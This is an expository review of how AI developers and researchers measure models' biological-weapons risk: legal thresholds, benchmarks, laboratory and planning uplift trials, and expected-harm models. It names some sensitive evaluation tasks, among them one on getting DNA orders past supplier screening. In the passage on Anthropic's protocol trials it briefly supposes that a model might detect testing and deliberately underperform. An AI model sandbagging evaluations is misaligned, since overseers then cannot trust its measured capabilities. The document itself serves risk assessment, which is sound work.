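*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a new exercise on novelty, in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards. The experts concluded that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats and struggled to combine known concepts into novel ones.

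This is reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether the model is below Critical. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, whereas the Critical threshold concerns what a model could do for an expert. An expert might supply the ideas and need the model only to develop them. OpenAI also commissioned a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. This test is relevant to the automation clause, but OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

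In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the models deserve the Critical label for biology but is not confident in that judgment.

### Laws that define harm instead of agents

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by its consequences. According to Anterola and colleagues, companies must mitigate risks that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. They report that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. These thresholds apply regardless of which agent caused the harm or whether that agent was new.

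SB 53's figures are far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the law but would not reach the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The difference matters less for OpenAI's High threshold, which sets no minimum number of deaths, than for its Critical threshold, which OpenAI explains by referring to millions of deaths.

An attack with a listed agent can also cause too little harm to meet the law's threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, so on casualties alone they would fall below the figure in SB 53. A policy based on the agent would still place the attack in the most serious group, because anthrax is in Category A.

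The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to assess CBRN risks, but leaves them to define their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has CBRN tiers separate from the levels in its Preparedness Framework, so anyone who says a model is in a certain tier has to specify which document they mean.

A definition based on harm, like the Biological Weapons Convention's ban based on purpose, doesn't go out of date when someone creates a new agent. But a developer must decide whether to release a model before any harm has occurred, so the definition still needs to describe the abilities that would make such harm likely and include some way to estimate how likely it is. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical limit from expected harm, but found too little evidence in biology to support one.

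## Choosing the agents and tasks that an evaluation covers

Developers that have adopted a capability threshold have to test whether their models reach it, and they often start with a *benchmark*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a benchmark as a set of safety-relevant questions or tasks for testing models and comparing their answers. No benchmark can cover every agent and everything that someone might try to do with it, so its writers have to choose a sample. Readers then treat the score as evidence about biological risk in general.

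An evaluation can cover a much narrower range of topics than the conclusion drawn from it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the biological threshold of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. A model reaches the threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps design novel weapons that are more damaging. G42 first checks a language model's accuracy on public biology benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. The company also plans more demanding tests, but the first result depends on which topics the question writers chose.

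### What a sample can show

If a tester is worried about 20 agents and 50 tasks, there are 1,000 combinations, and 100 questions can cover at most a tenth of them. If the tester drew the combinations at random, a statistician could calculate a margin of error for the rest. In practice, the selection isn't random, because experts write about subjects they know, avoid questions they consider too dangerous, and often prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Repeating the test shows how consistently a model handles the same questions, but not how it would handle others.

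A total score can also mislead readers about the questions that testers did ask. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, point out that 10 or 20 questions may depend on the same underlying skill. A model that acquires the skill then appears to have improved in 10 or 20 ways. A low score can also be falsely reassuring. A model might answer only 25% of the questions about practical know-how, but those answers could together provide fairly complete instructions for one task, making the model a great help with it.

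In another of their examples, two models answer 100 questions, divided into ten groups of ten. One model gets four right in every group, and the other gets all ten right in five groups and none right in the rest. The second model scores higher, 50 to 40, but it may be less dangerous if the five groups it gets right matter less than the others.

### Testing with harmless stand-ins

Many testers use the lists to decide which agents to leave out. According to Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, they replace select agents and organisms associated with military programmes with less dangerous ones, to reduce the risk of publishing something useful to an attacker.

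Laboratory safety also affects the choice of agents and tasks. Testing whether a gene or protein designed by a model works usually requires making it, and a dangerous design could cause an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025). An ideal proxy would measure the ability of concern accurately with little risk of an accident.

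A stand-in is a good test if the model would do about as well with the real agent. This is most likely for routine steps that are much the same for any organism. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit. The first versions often contained errors in the robot's commands, which the model corrected when a human assistant showed it the error messages. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The material was harmless, but joining DNA is a standard technique, so the result is reasonable evidence of how well the model would do at that step in other projects.

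Generalising from one organism to another is riskier when the task depends on the particular organism. Ackerman and colleagues note that there is less public information about laboratory work with plague bacteria than with *E. coli*, a common laboratory species, but a lot of historical writing about plague as a weapon. A model trained on these sources might do worse on plague than on *E. coli* in some areas and better in others. Testers who use *E. coli* as a stand-in for plague therefore can't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

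One version of the benchmark that Ackerman and colleagues developed has a placeholder instead of the name of a bacterium. Testers can use it to ask the same question about several species, and could then measure how much using a stand-in species changes the result. In their pilot, the researchers pooled the answers about different bacteria and didn't report this comparison.

### How four evaluations chose their content

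WMDP-Bio is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, according to Ackerman and colleagues, which experts wrote to cover hazardous biological knowledge. Marshall and colleagues report that researchers have used the questions both as a stand-in for the ability to cause harm and as a target when removing knowledge from models. A high score shows that a model has knowledge related to weapons, but it doesn't show that the model could help someone make one.

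The Virology Capabilities Test, by researchers led by Jasper Götting of SecureBio (2025), is closer to laboratory work. It consists of difficult questions about what went wrong in virology experiments, and it covers methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses. A scientist whose experiment has failed needs this kind of help more than a textbook fact. The test covers only viruses, so it gives little evidence of how well a model would help with bacteria or toxins.

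The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework starts from what an attacker would have to do. Ten biosecurity experts, whose backgrounds included the FBI, the White House science office and universities, helped divide an attack with bacteria into nine categories and 117 tasks. The categories cover decisions and secrecy as well as biology, because an attack can fail for nonscientific reasons. The experts left out tasks common to all terrorism and chose ones they expected to remain relevant for at least five years.

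Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. Ackerman and colleagues included the non-experts to imitate attackers without much training. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) selected the final benchmark's 1,010 prompts from more than 7,000 candidates. They had collected the candidates by writing new prompts, having people play attackers and searching existing benchmarks.

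This breadth partly addresses an older criticism. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biology. It also argued that analysts should consider the whole chain of steps, including access to materials, skills and laboratories. Models have improved greatly since then, but that advice still applies. A written benchmark can include questions about every step, but it can't show whether an attacker could carry them out.

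ABC-Bench, also from SecureBio, tests AI systems that can run software and, for some tasks, search the web. It has only three tasks, each with up to ten variations:

- designing pieces of DNA that fit together
- writing a program for a laboratory robot
- getting a DNA order past a supplier's screening

Liu and colleagues chose their three tasks because each is a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence and a computer can grade the results. They acknowledge that the tasks don't cover the whole route and that a system can do most of the work by writing code.

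| Evaluation | What the test contains | Rule for choosing the content | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (2024) | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | Hazardous biological knowledge | GPT-4 answered 60–75% correctly |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | Difficult questions about virology experiments | Practical problems with dual-use methods | Models did better than human experts |
| Biothreat Benchmark Generation (2025) | 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacteria | Tasks in an attack that web searches don't easily solve | 10% of one model's answers were rated accurate, complete and hazardous |
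| ABC-Bench (2026) | Three tasks with up to ten variations each | Steps towards a hazardous DNA sequence that a computer can grade | Models averaged 39–100% on the tasks they attempted, and experts 20–33% |

None of the four tests bases its scope on an official agent list. The two older tests mainly select areas of knowledge, and the two newer ones select tasks. But a task-based test can still be limited to certain organisms, since the 1,010 prompts about bacteria provide no direct evidence about viruses. Refusal benchmarks require similar choices, and Marshall and colleagues wrote extra prompts after checking which types of agent they had neglected.

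### What the scores are compared with

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same questions, and even that comparison may not show how much a model would help someone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 60–75% on WMDP, while several studies found that the models they tested didn't help people significantly more than the internet did. It also notes that real attackers face open-ended problems rather than multiple-choice questions. These results concern early models, so WMDP-Bio is more useful today for comparing models over time than for deciding whether a new one is safe.

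Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. Between 9 and 13 biologists completed each task. They had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. On average, they scored 33% on DNA design, 22% on the screening task and 20% on programming the robot. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on DNA design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% on the robot task.

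These gaps are large, but they probably exaggerate the models' advantage in biology. Biologists normally design DNA with specialised software or by hand, but Liu and colleagues asked participants to write code, and some made programming mistakes unrelated to their knowledge of biology. A fairer comparison would let people use their usual tools.

The researchers excluded refused attempts from the scores. Three models refused every attempt at the screening task, so the claim that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks can't apply to them. The highest score on the screening task was 78%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models that refused might have done better or worse, so a comparison of the models' capabilities has to treat their results as missing, not as zero.

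The bacterial benchmark has no human score. Instead, its developers kept a prompt only if someone using ordinary search tools could not easily answer it. This prevents a model from earning a high score by repeating what a quick search would find. But search tools change, so the developers would need to recheck the prompts periodically.

Ackerman and colleagues tried the benchmark on one open-source model, which they didn't name for security reasons. Fifteen experts rated the model's answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The stricter of two standards counted any rating of 6 or more as a concern. By that standard, 87.7% of the answers were accurate enough to cause concern, 42.3% were complete enough and 17.8% were hazardous enough. Only 10.0% met all three conditions.

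The researchers converted such percentages into letter grades, with A the safest and F the worst. The model got an F for accuracy and an A for potential harm. Its overall grade of B+ averaged three measures, one of which counted answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete. For that measure, the paper reports 47.6% overall but between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories. These figures are inconsistent, because an overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The overall figure earned a C, but every category figure earned an F. On the usual scale, where A is worth 4 points and F is worth 0, replacing the C with an F would lower the model's overall grade to about B−.

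### Testing for pandemic capabilities first

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) proposed testing whether a model makes it substantially easier to do work that could cause a pandemic in people, or comparable damage to animals, plants or the environment. The user's intentions would not matter, so accidents would be included. They criticised asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" because they thought the phrase was ambiguous, left out important risks and was hard to apply to anything but a language model. A biological model, for example, may produce a sequence without writing any plan.

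A year later, Pannu and colleagues also argued explicitly against organising tests around listed pathogens. Modern biotechnology often uses parts of organisms to create new traits, so a list of whole organisms is a poor guide to what a model might make possible. A list can also give people a false sense of security. Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. They accept that lists are useful for restricting access to whole organisms, for instance through export controls.

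Testers don't have the resources to examine every possible accident or crime. Pannu and colleagues think evaluations should start with pandemics, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed.

They also drew up a list of *capabilities of concern* for biological AI models. It is based on the US research policy of May 2024 and matches 13 experimental outcomes with examples of what a model might do:

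| Part of the 2024 policy | Number of outcomes | What the outcomes have in common | Priority for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 9 | They make an agent or toxin more harmful, more easily spread or harder to detect or treat | After Category 2 |
| Category 2 | 4 | They create, enhance or recreate a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | First |

In May 2025, only one of the capabilities on the list had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. The others were forecasts or work in progress. The government has since replaced the policy, but testers can still use the list because it describes biological changes and doesn't depend on the policy's legal force.

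Testers who start from capabilities still have to choose which agents to use and justify that choice. A test of how well a model predicts the effects of mutations, for instance, has to use mutations in particular organisms or proteins. The developers of Evo 2 adapted an existing set of protein tests called ProteinGym for their biosecurity evaluation, so the proteins in that set determined the sample. Bloomfield and colleagues based their data levels on the capabilities of concern, but also had to specify groups of viruses.

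### The case for testing smaller attacks

Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their priorities differ from those of traditional biosafety, which focuses more on common but less severe risks. Many potential attackers could not carry out an advanced project even with a model's help. Ackerman and colleagues argue that testers should take low-skilled attackers seriously because they are more likely than skilled ones to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help and can still do substantial harm. Low-skilled attackers would probably choose a simple agent and ask basic questions about it. Testing whether a model can design a new virus would reveal little about how well it answers those questions.

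The California and New York laws that Anterola and colleagues describe also give developers a reason to consider smaller attacks. An attack with a known, non-contagious agent could exceed the laws' threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries without coming close to a pandemic. A developer that tested its models only for the ability to help cause a pandemic could miss a risk that these laws require it to reduce.

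*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives some support to basing evaluations on listed agents. It recommends concentrating in the near term on "empirically tractable threats" and warns against speculation that confuses what a model can do with what an attacker could accomplish. But its examples are mostly new techniques, such as automated laboratory work, rather than attacks with listed agents, so it gives more support to choosing tests by what can be measured than by what is on a list.

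The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of model in mind. Pannu and colleagues drew up their 2025 list for biological models, which mostly help people who already have some expertise. Ackerman and colleagues designed their benchmark for language models, which anyone can query. OpenAI's thresholds are divided similarly, so tests for the High threshold can sensibly be based on known agents, and tests for the Critical threshold on pandemic capabilities.

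The choice is harder for a developer that can run only one set of tests. It depends on how much less likely a pandemic-scale attack is than a small one, and specialists' estimates of such risks differ greatly. For a chatbot open to the public, leaving out known agents would be hard to defend, because novices are the users most likely to depend on its help.

### How weighting changes the result

Testers who agree on the agents can still reach opposite conclusions from the same answers if they weight the agents differently. Suppose a developer tests a model on three agents and promises stronger safeguards if the average score reaches 50%. The model scores 80% on agent P, 70% on agent Q and 30% on agent R. R is contagious and could kill far more people than the others, but an attacker is most likely to use P.

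| How the developer weights the agents | Weight of P | Weight of Q | Weight of R | Average score | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 60% | Yes |
| By likelihood of use | 60% | 30% | 10% | 72% | Yes |
| By possible deaths | 10% | 10% | 80% | 39% | No |

Of the three weightings, only weighting by deaths lets the developer release the model here without stronger safeguards, even though it seems the most cautious choice. Because the model is weak on R, the average hides how much it could help with P. If the model had scored 80% on R and 30% on P, weighting by deaths would have given the highest average of the three.

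A developer can also set weights unintentionally. If the test has 80 questions about R and ten each about P and Q, the percentage of correct answers will be 39%, the same as if the developer had chosen to give R 80% of the weight. The number of questions may only reflect which agent the experts found easiest to write about.

If evaluators published a separate score for each agent or group of agents, readers could apply their own weights. Where the agents' names are too sensitive to publish, broader labels would still help. Wintermute and colleagues, for instance, labelled each of their 107 refusal tasks by class of agent and biosafety level.

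A developer could instead act on the highest score for any agent, which would trigger safeguards in this example whatever the weights. This rule makes sense if an attacker can choose the agent that the model knows best. But it becomes stricter as testers add agents, because each new score is another chance for a model to reach 50% by luck. The developer would need enough questions about each agent to tell ability from luck.

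## From test scores to a measurable risk threshold

A benchmark score doesn't show how much harm a model could help cause, so developers have to decide which scores should worry them. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a separate threshold for most of its biology tests. On 33 questions about biological weapons, the threshold was to match or beat experts on more than 80%. Opus 4 beat them on 17. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the threshold was the experts' average score of 22.1%, which an earlier Claude model had already passed. Anthropic found no clear threshold for a test of creative biology, and treated a score close to the earlier model's as weak evidence that the risk had not grown.

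These thresholds compare a model with experts or with its predecessors. They don't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or how many people it would harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues try to connect test results to both through a model of expected harm.

### Attempts, success and harm

The model has three terms:

Risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

*N* is the number of attempted attacks per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm from a successful attack. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues measure *H* in casualties. With four attempts a year, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 deaths per success, the expected toll is 4 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 40 deaths a year. Analysts calculate the risk with and without AI for each type of attack, and the difference is the expected harm that AI adds.

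AI could increase any of the three terms, but most of the evidence is about *P*. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people and ask them to attempt a task, so the result can't show whether access to a model would lead more people to try.

The added harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor of 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if the developer restricts access and can be higher if anyone can download the model. When they applied this method to cybersecurity, they had to choose the factors themselves because they lacked measurements of how well access restrictions work.

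They calculate *P* by dividing an attack into stages and multiplying the probabilities of passing each one, much as the Department of Homeland Security did with its event tree:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Each probability applies only to attackers who have passed all the earlier stages. Suppose one attacker in ten has the skill to pass two difficult stages, and the other nine would fail both. Then 10% of attackers would pass both stages. Multiplying each stage's 10% pass rate among all attackers would give 1%, which is too low because everyone who passes the first stage also passes the second.

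### A worked example

Some stages are hard mainly because attackers lack information, which a language model can provide. Others require materials or hands-on skill. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Main obstacle | Without AI | With perfect help at stage 1 | With perfect help at stages 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Materials | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
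| 3 | Information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Hands-on skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Materials and hands-on skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole attempt | | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Without AI, one attempt in 4,000 succeeds. Perfect help at the first stage doubles the success rate to one in 2,000, an increase of only 0.025 percentage points. Perfect help at both information stages raises it to one in 1,000. Better information can't raise it further, because 999 attempts in 1,000 still fail at the other three stages.

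Help with the other stages could matter more because they leave more room for improvement. A model that only raised each of the three 0.1 probabilities to 0.2 would make the success rate eight times as high. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to weaken some of these obstacles. They also cite research suggesting that hands-on skill may now protect less against misuse, but note that none of this research demonstrates a complete attack.

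### Why ratios and absolute thresholds disagree

A developer could act when a model doubles an attack's chance of success, or when it raises that chance by at least one percentage point. These rules can lead to opposite decisions. The table compares the difficult attack from the example with an easier one, assuming four attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success in both cases.

| | Difficult attack | Easier attack |
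|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 0.025% | 20% |
| Success rate with AI | 0.05% | 30% |
| Ratio | 2 | 1.5 |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.025 | 10 |
| Extra expected deaths per year | 10 | 4,000 |
| Does it meet a threshold of doubling? | Yes | No |
| Does it meet a threshold of one percentage point? | No | Yes |

The ratio is the wrong measure here, since the change that falls below the doubling threshold adds 400 times as many expected deaths. But an absolute threshold can also be misleading if it doesn't account for the size of the attack. If the difficult attack would kill 10 million people, the extra 0.025 percentage points would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, more than the easier attack adds.

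A threshold based on expected deaths would avoid both mistakes, but evaluators would need to estimate *N*, *P* and *H*. Although ratios don't measure risk, they are convenient to report because researchers can calculate them from an experiment without knowing how many people would attempt an attack.

### Alternative routes through a stage

An attacker may have more than one way to pass a stage. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

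*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × …

In the worked example, stage 2 has one route with a 10% chance of success. A second route with the same chance would raise the probability of passing the stage to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The chance of completing the whole attempt would rise from 0.025% to 0.0475%, although neither route is easier. An analyst who counted only one route would underestimate the risk by almost half.

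Routes are rarely fully independent. An attacker who fails on one route for lack of skill may fail on the other for the same reason, so the true probability probably lies between 10% and 19%. Anterola and colleagues think two of their stages have alternative routes, but they say this judgement is contested and may depend on the type of attacker.

A safeguard that blocks one route is less useful when others are available. Alternative routes also make it harder to interpret a test that required participants to use a particular method, because a model might help more with a method the researchers excluded.

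### Trials in real laboratories

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make a common bacterium produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

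On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26% of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so these rates don't show what novices could do alone.

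The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. An earlier version of the system, which could also use video and audio, often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should focus on how a model helps people instead of seeking statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. But a developer with a numerical threshold also needs to know the size of the effect, and ten people are too few to measure it.

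Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to two groups. Both could search the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block risky biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. They received objectives but no protocols, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

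The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

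The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A separate panel of specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given how few people succeeded without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days earlier. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

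The stage model requires the ratio at each stage among people who passed the earlier ones, so it would be a mistake to put this average into the model and multiply it by itself. For three tasks, that would give a ratio of 2.9, but the same statistical analysis estimated only 1.32 for completing the three core tasks.

The trial also showed why a good benchmark score may not help a novice. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis.

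Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the obstacles in the stage model. It also tested models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Designers of such trials have to decide how hard the tasks should be. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without the model, so that any help it gives is easy to detect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the core tasks were so hard that few people completed them even with help. Both teams recommend recording progress at each step, which lets researchers compare results even when nobody finishes.

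### Trials on computers and on paper

Models helped novices much more with tasks they could do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

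Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. More practice might increase the uplift. However, the novices knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the published questions online.

The contrast with the laboratory trial supports separating information stages from hands-on stages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. But an accuracy ratio of 4.16 doesn't mean that an attack would be 4.16 times as likely to succeed. In the worked example, the first stage already had a 50% success rate, so help could at most double it.

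Other researchers have asked people to plan an attack and had experts judge the plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind at RAND, a US research organisation, which randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The experts' ratings of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64), according to a later review by Amazon researchers. RAND concluded that the models then available did not measurably change the risk.

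RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The study also had only 15 teams and could have missed a moderate effect. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mouton and colleagues wanted future tests to include more models and researchers and to remove unhelpful sources of variation.

Anthropic ran its own planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes two groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, found no comparable trial by the six other developers it reviewed.

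According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic's testers found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. In the stage model, an error at one stage can cancel a gain at another.

Anthropic also tests whether models help people write better laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that participants scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

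Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so the rise and fall may be due to chance. A model might also detect that it is being tested and score lower than it could. The tests may have changed too. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial, and the table of contents of the Opus 4.6 card also lists a section on an uplift trial in creative biology.

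Doubling a protocol's score also does not necessarily double its chance of success. A protocol with one fatal error may earn most of the marks and still fail every time. Correcting that error would raise the score only slightly but could greatly improve the chance of success in the laboratory.

### Amazon's framework for deciding when uplift matters

Developers can make a planning trial easier to interpret by deciding beforehand how large an effect would count. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, propose rules for this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tried the rules on a frontier model before its release.

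The framework defines who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the plan must cover, and how much improvement is "material". For biology, participants must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. The scenarios involve at least 100 casualties, a much lower bar than the millions of deaths OpenAI mentions when explaining its Critical threshold.

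The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and produced usable plans from 527 participants or teams. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups:

- One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.
- Another planned only without the model.
- The last planned with the model from the start.

This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. They scored the accuracy and completeness of each part and estimated its chance of success.

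Uplift counts as material only if at least one measure improves by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for testing many measures at once, and by at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the model must raise the average by at least ten percentage points. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones.

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for radiological threats but not for biological ones. But experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, above the framework's 10% threshold for that measure. A model can therefore explain a subject well without improving people's plans enough to meet the main threshold. After Amazon added safeguards against the radiological uplift, the researchers retested the model, and it no longer met the thresholds.

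The rule for material uplift works better for probable events than for rare ones. If a model raised the estimated chance of success from 2% to 7%, the chance would be three and a half times as high, but the increase would be only half of what the rule requires. Such a change could matter a great deal in an attack that might kill thousands of people. The rule makes false alarms less likely but real effects easier to miss.

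Requiring uplift in both new and revised plans has the same drawback. A model might turn someone with no plan into a competent planner but add little to an existing plan, and that large benefit to the novice would not count as material. The test of revised plans also lacks a comparison group that spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. This would exaggerate uplift, so it can't explain why the study found none in biology.

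The result for biology also depends on the scenario. Gupta and colleagues assigned participants an agent and a target so the plans could be compared, but we don't know whether the model would have helped more with another agent. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' probabilities are untested judgements.

### Why biology has no numerical threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues wanted to propose a minimum threshold that every developer could use. They looked for a test that left room to distinguish better models, had support from people outside one company, and covered the whole process of an attack. They found no biological test that met all three conditions.

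| Test | Does it have room for higher scores? | Is it widely validated? | Does it cover the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes, with the best models at about 52% | Yes | No |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Predicting what a sequence does | Yes | Partly, since only Anthropic has used it | No |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Not applicable | Partly, since only Anthropic runs them | Yes |

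Anthropic called the virology test *saturated* in 2025 because its models had outscored the human experts. Anterola and colleagues disagree because the best models still get almost half the questions wrong. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the test can still be used to compare models with each other but can no longer show that a model is worse than an expert.

In cybersecurity, evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company network and count how often it completes all 32 steps of the attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed them in six of ten attempts. Biology has no equivalent test because nobody can safely run a complete attack.

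Analysts can't fill the gap with historical records either, because there have been too few attacks to check experts' estimates against. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't assign values to *N* or *H* for biology or calculate an expected number of casualties.

Under one possible future threshold, experts would give a range for an AI model's effect at each stage of an attack, and a computer would draw values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the whole attack. The model would meet the threshold if the 90th percentile of this distribution showed, for example, at least a doubling of the chance of success. Taken literally, this condition requires only a tenth of the simulations to show such an increase. Most of the gain would also have to come from the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill.

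This proposal reintroduces the problem with ratios. Anterola and colleagues begin with expected harm but end with a threshold based on how many times more likely success becomes. In the worked example, raising the probability of success at a hands-on stage from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the overall probability of success, adding 0.025 percentage points. Raising the first information stage from 0.5 to 1 has the same effect. Restricting the threshold to hands-on stages makes sense for monitoring where further gains are possible, but a doubling there is no more dangerous than a doubling elsewhere.

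Amazon's study provides some of what Anterola and colleagues found missing. Gupta and colleagues compared people working with and without an AI model, covered most of the steps in an attack and asked experts to estimate how likely success was at each step. Other developers would have to repeat the study, preferably with several biological agents, before anyone could treat its thresholds as a common standard. Laboratory trials would also have to show whether the experts' estimates predict what people can do.

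### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

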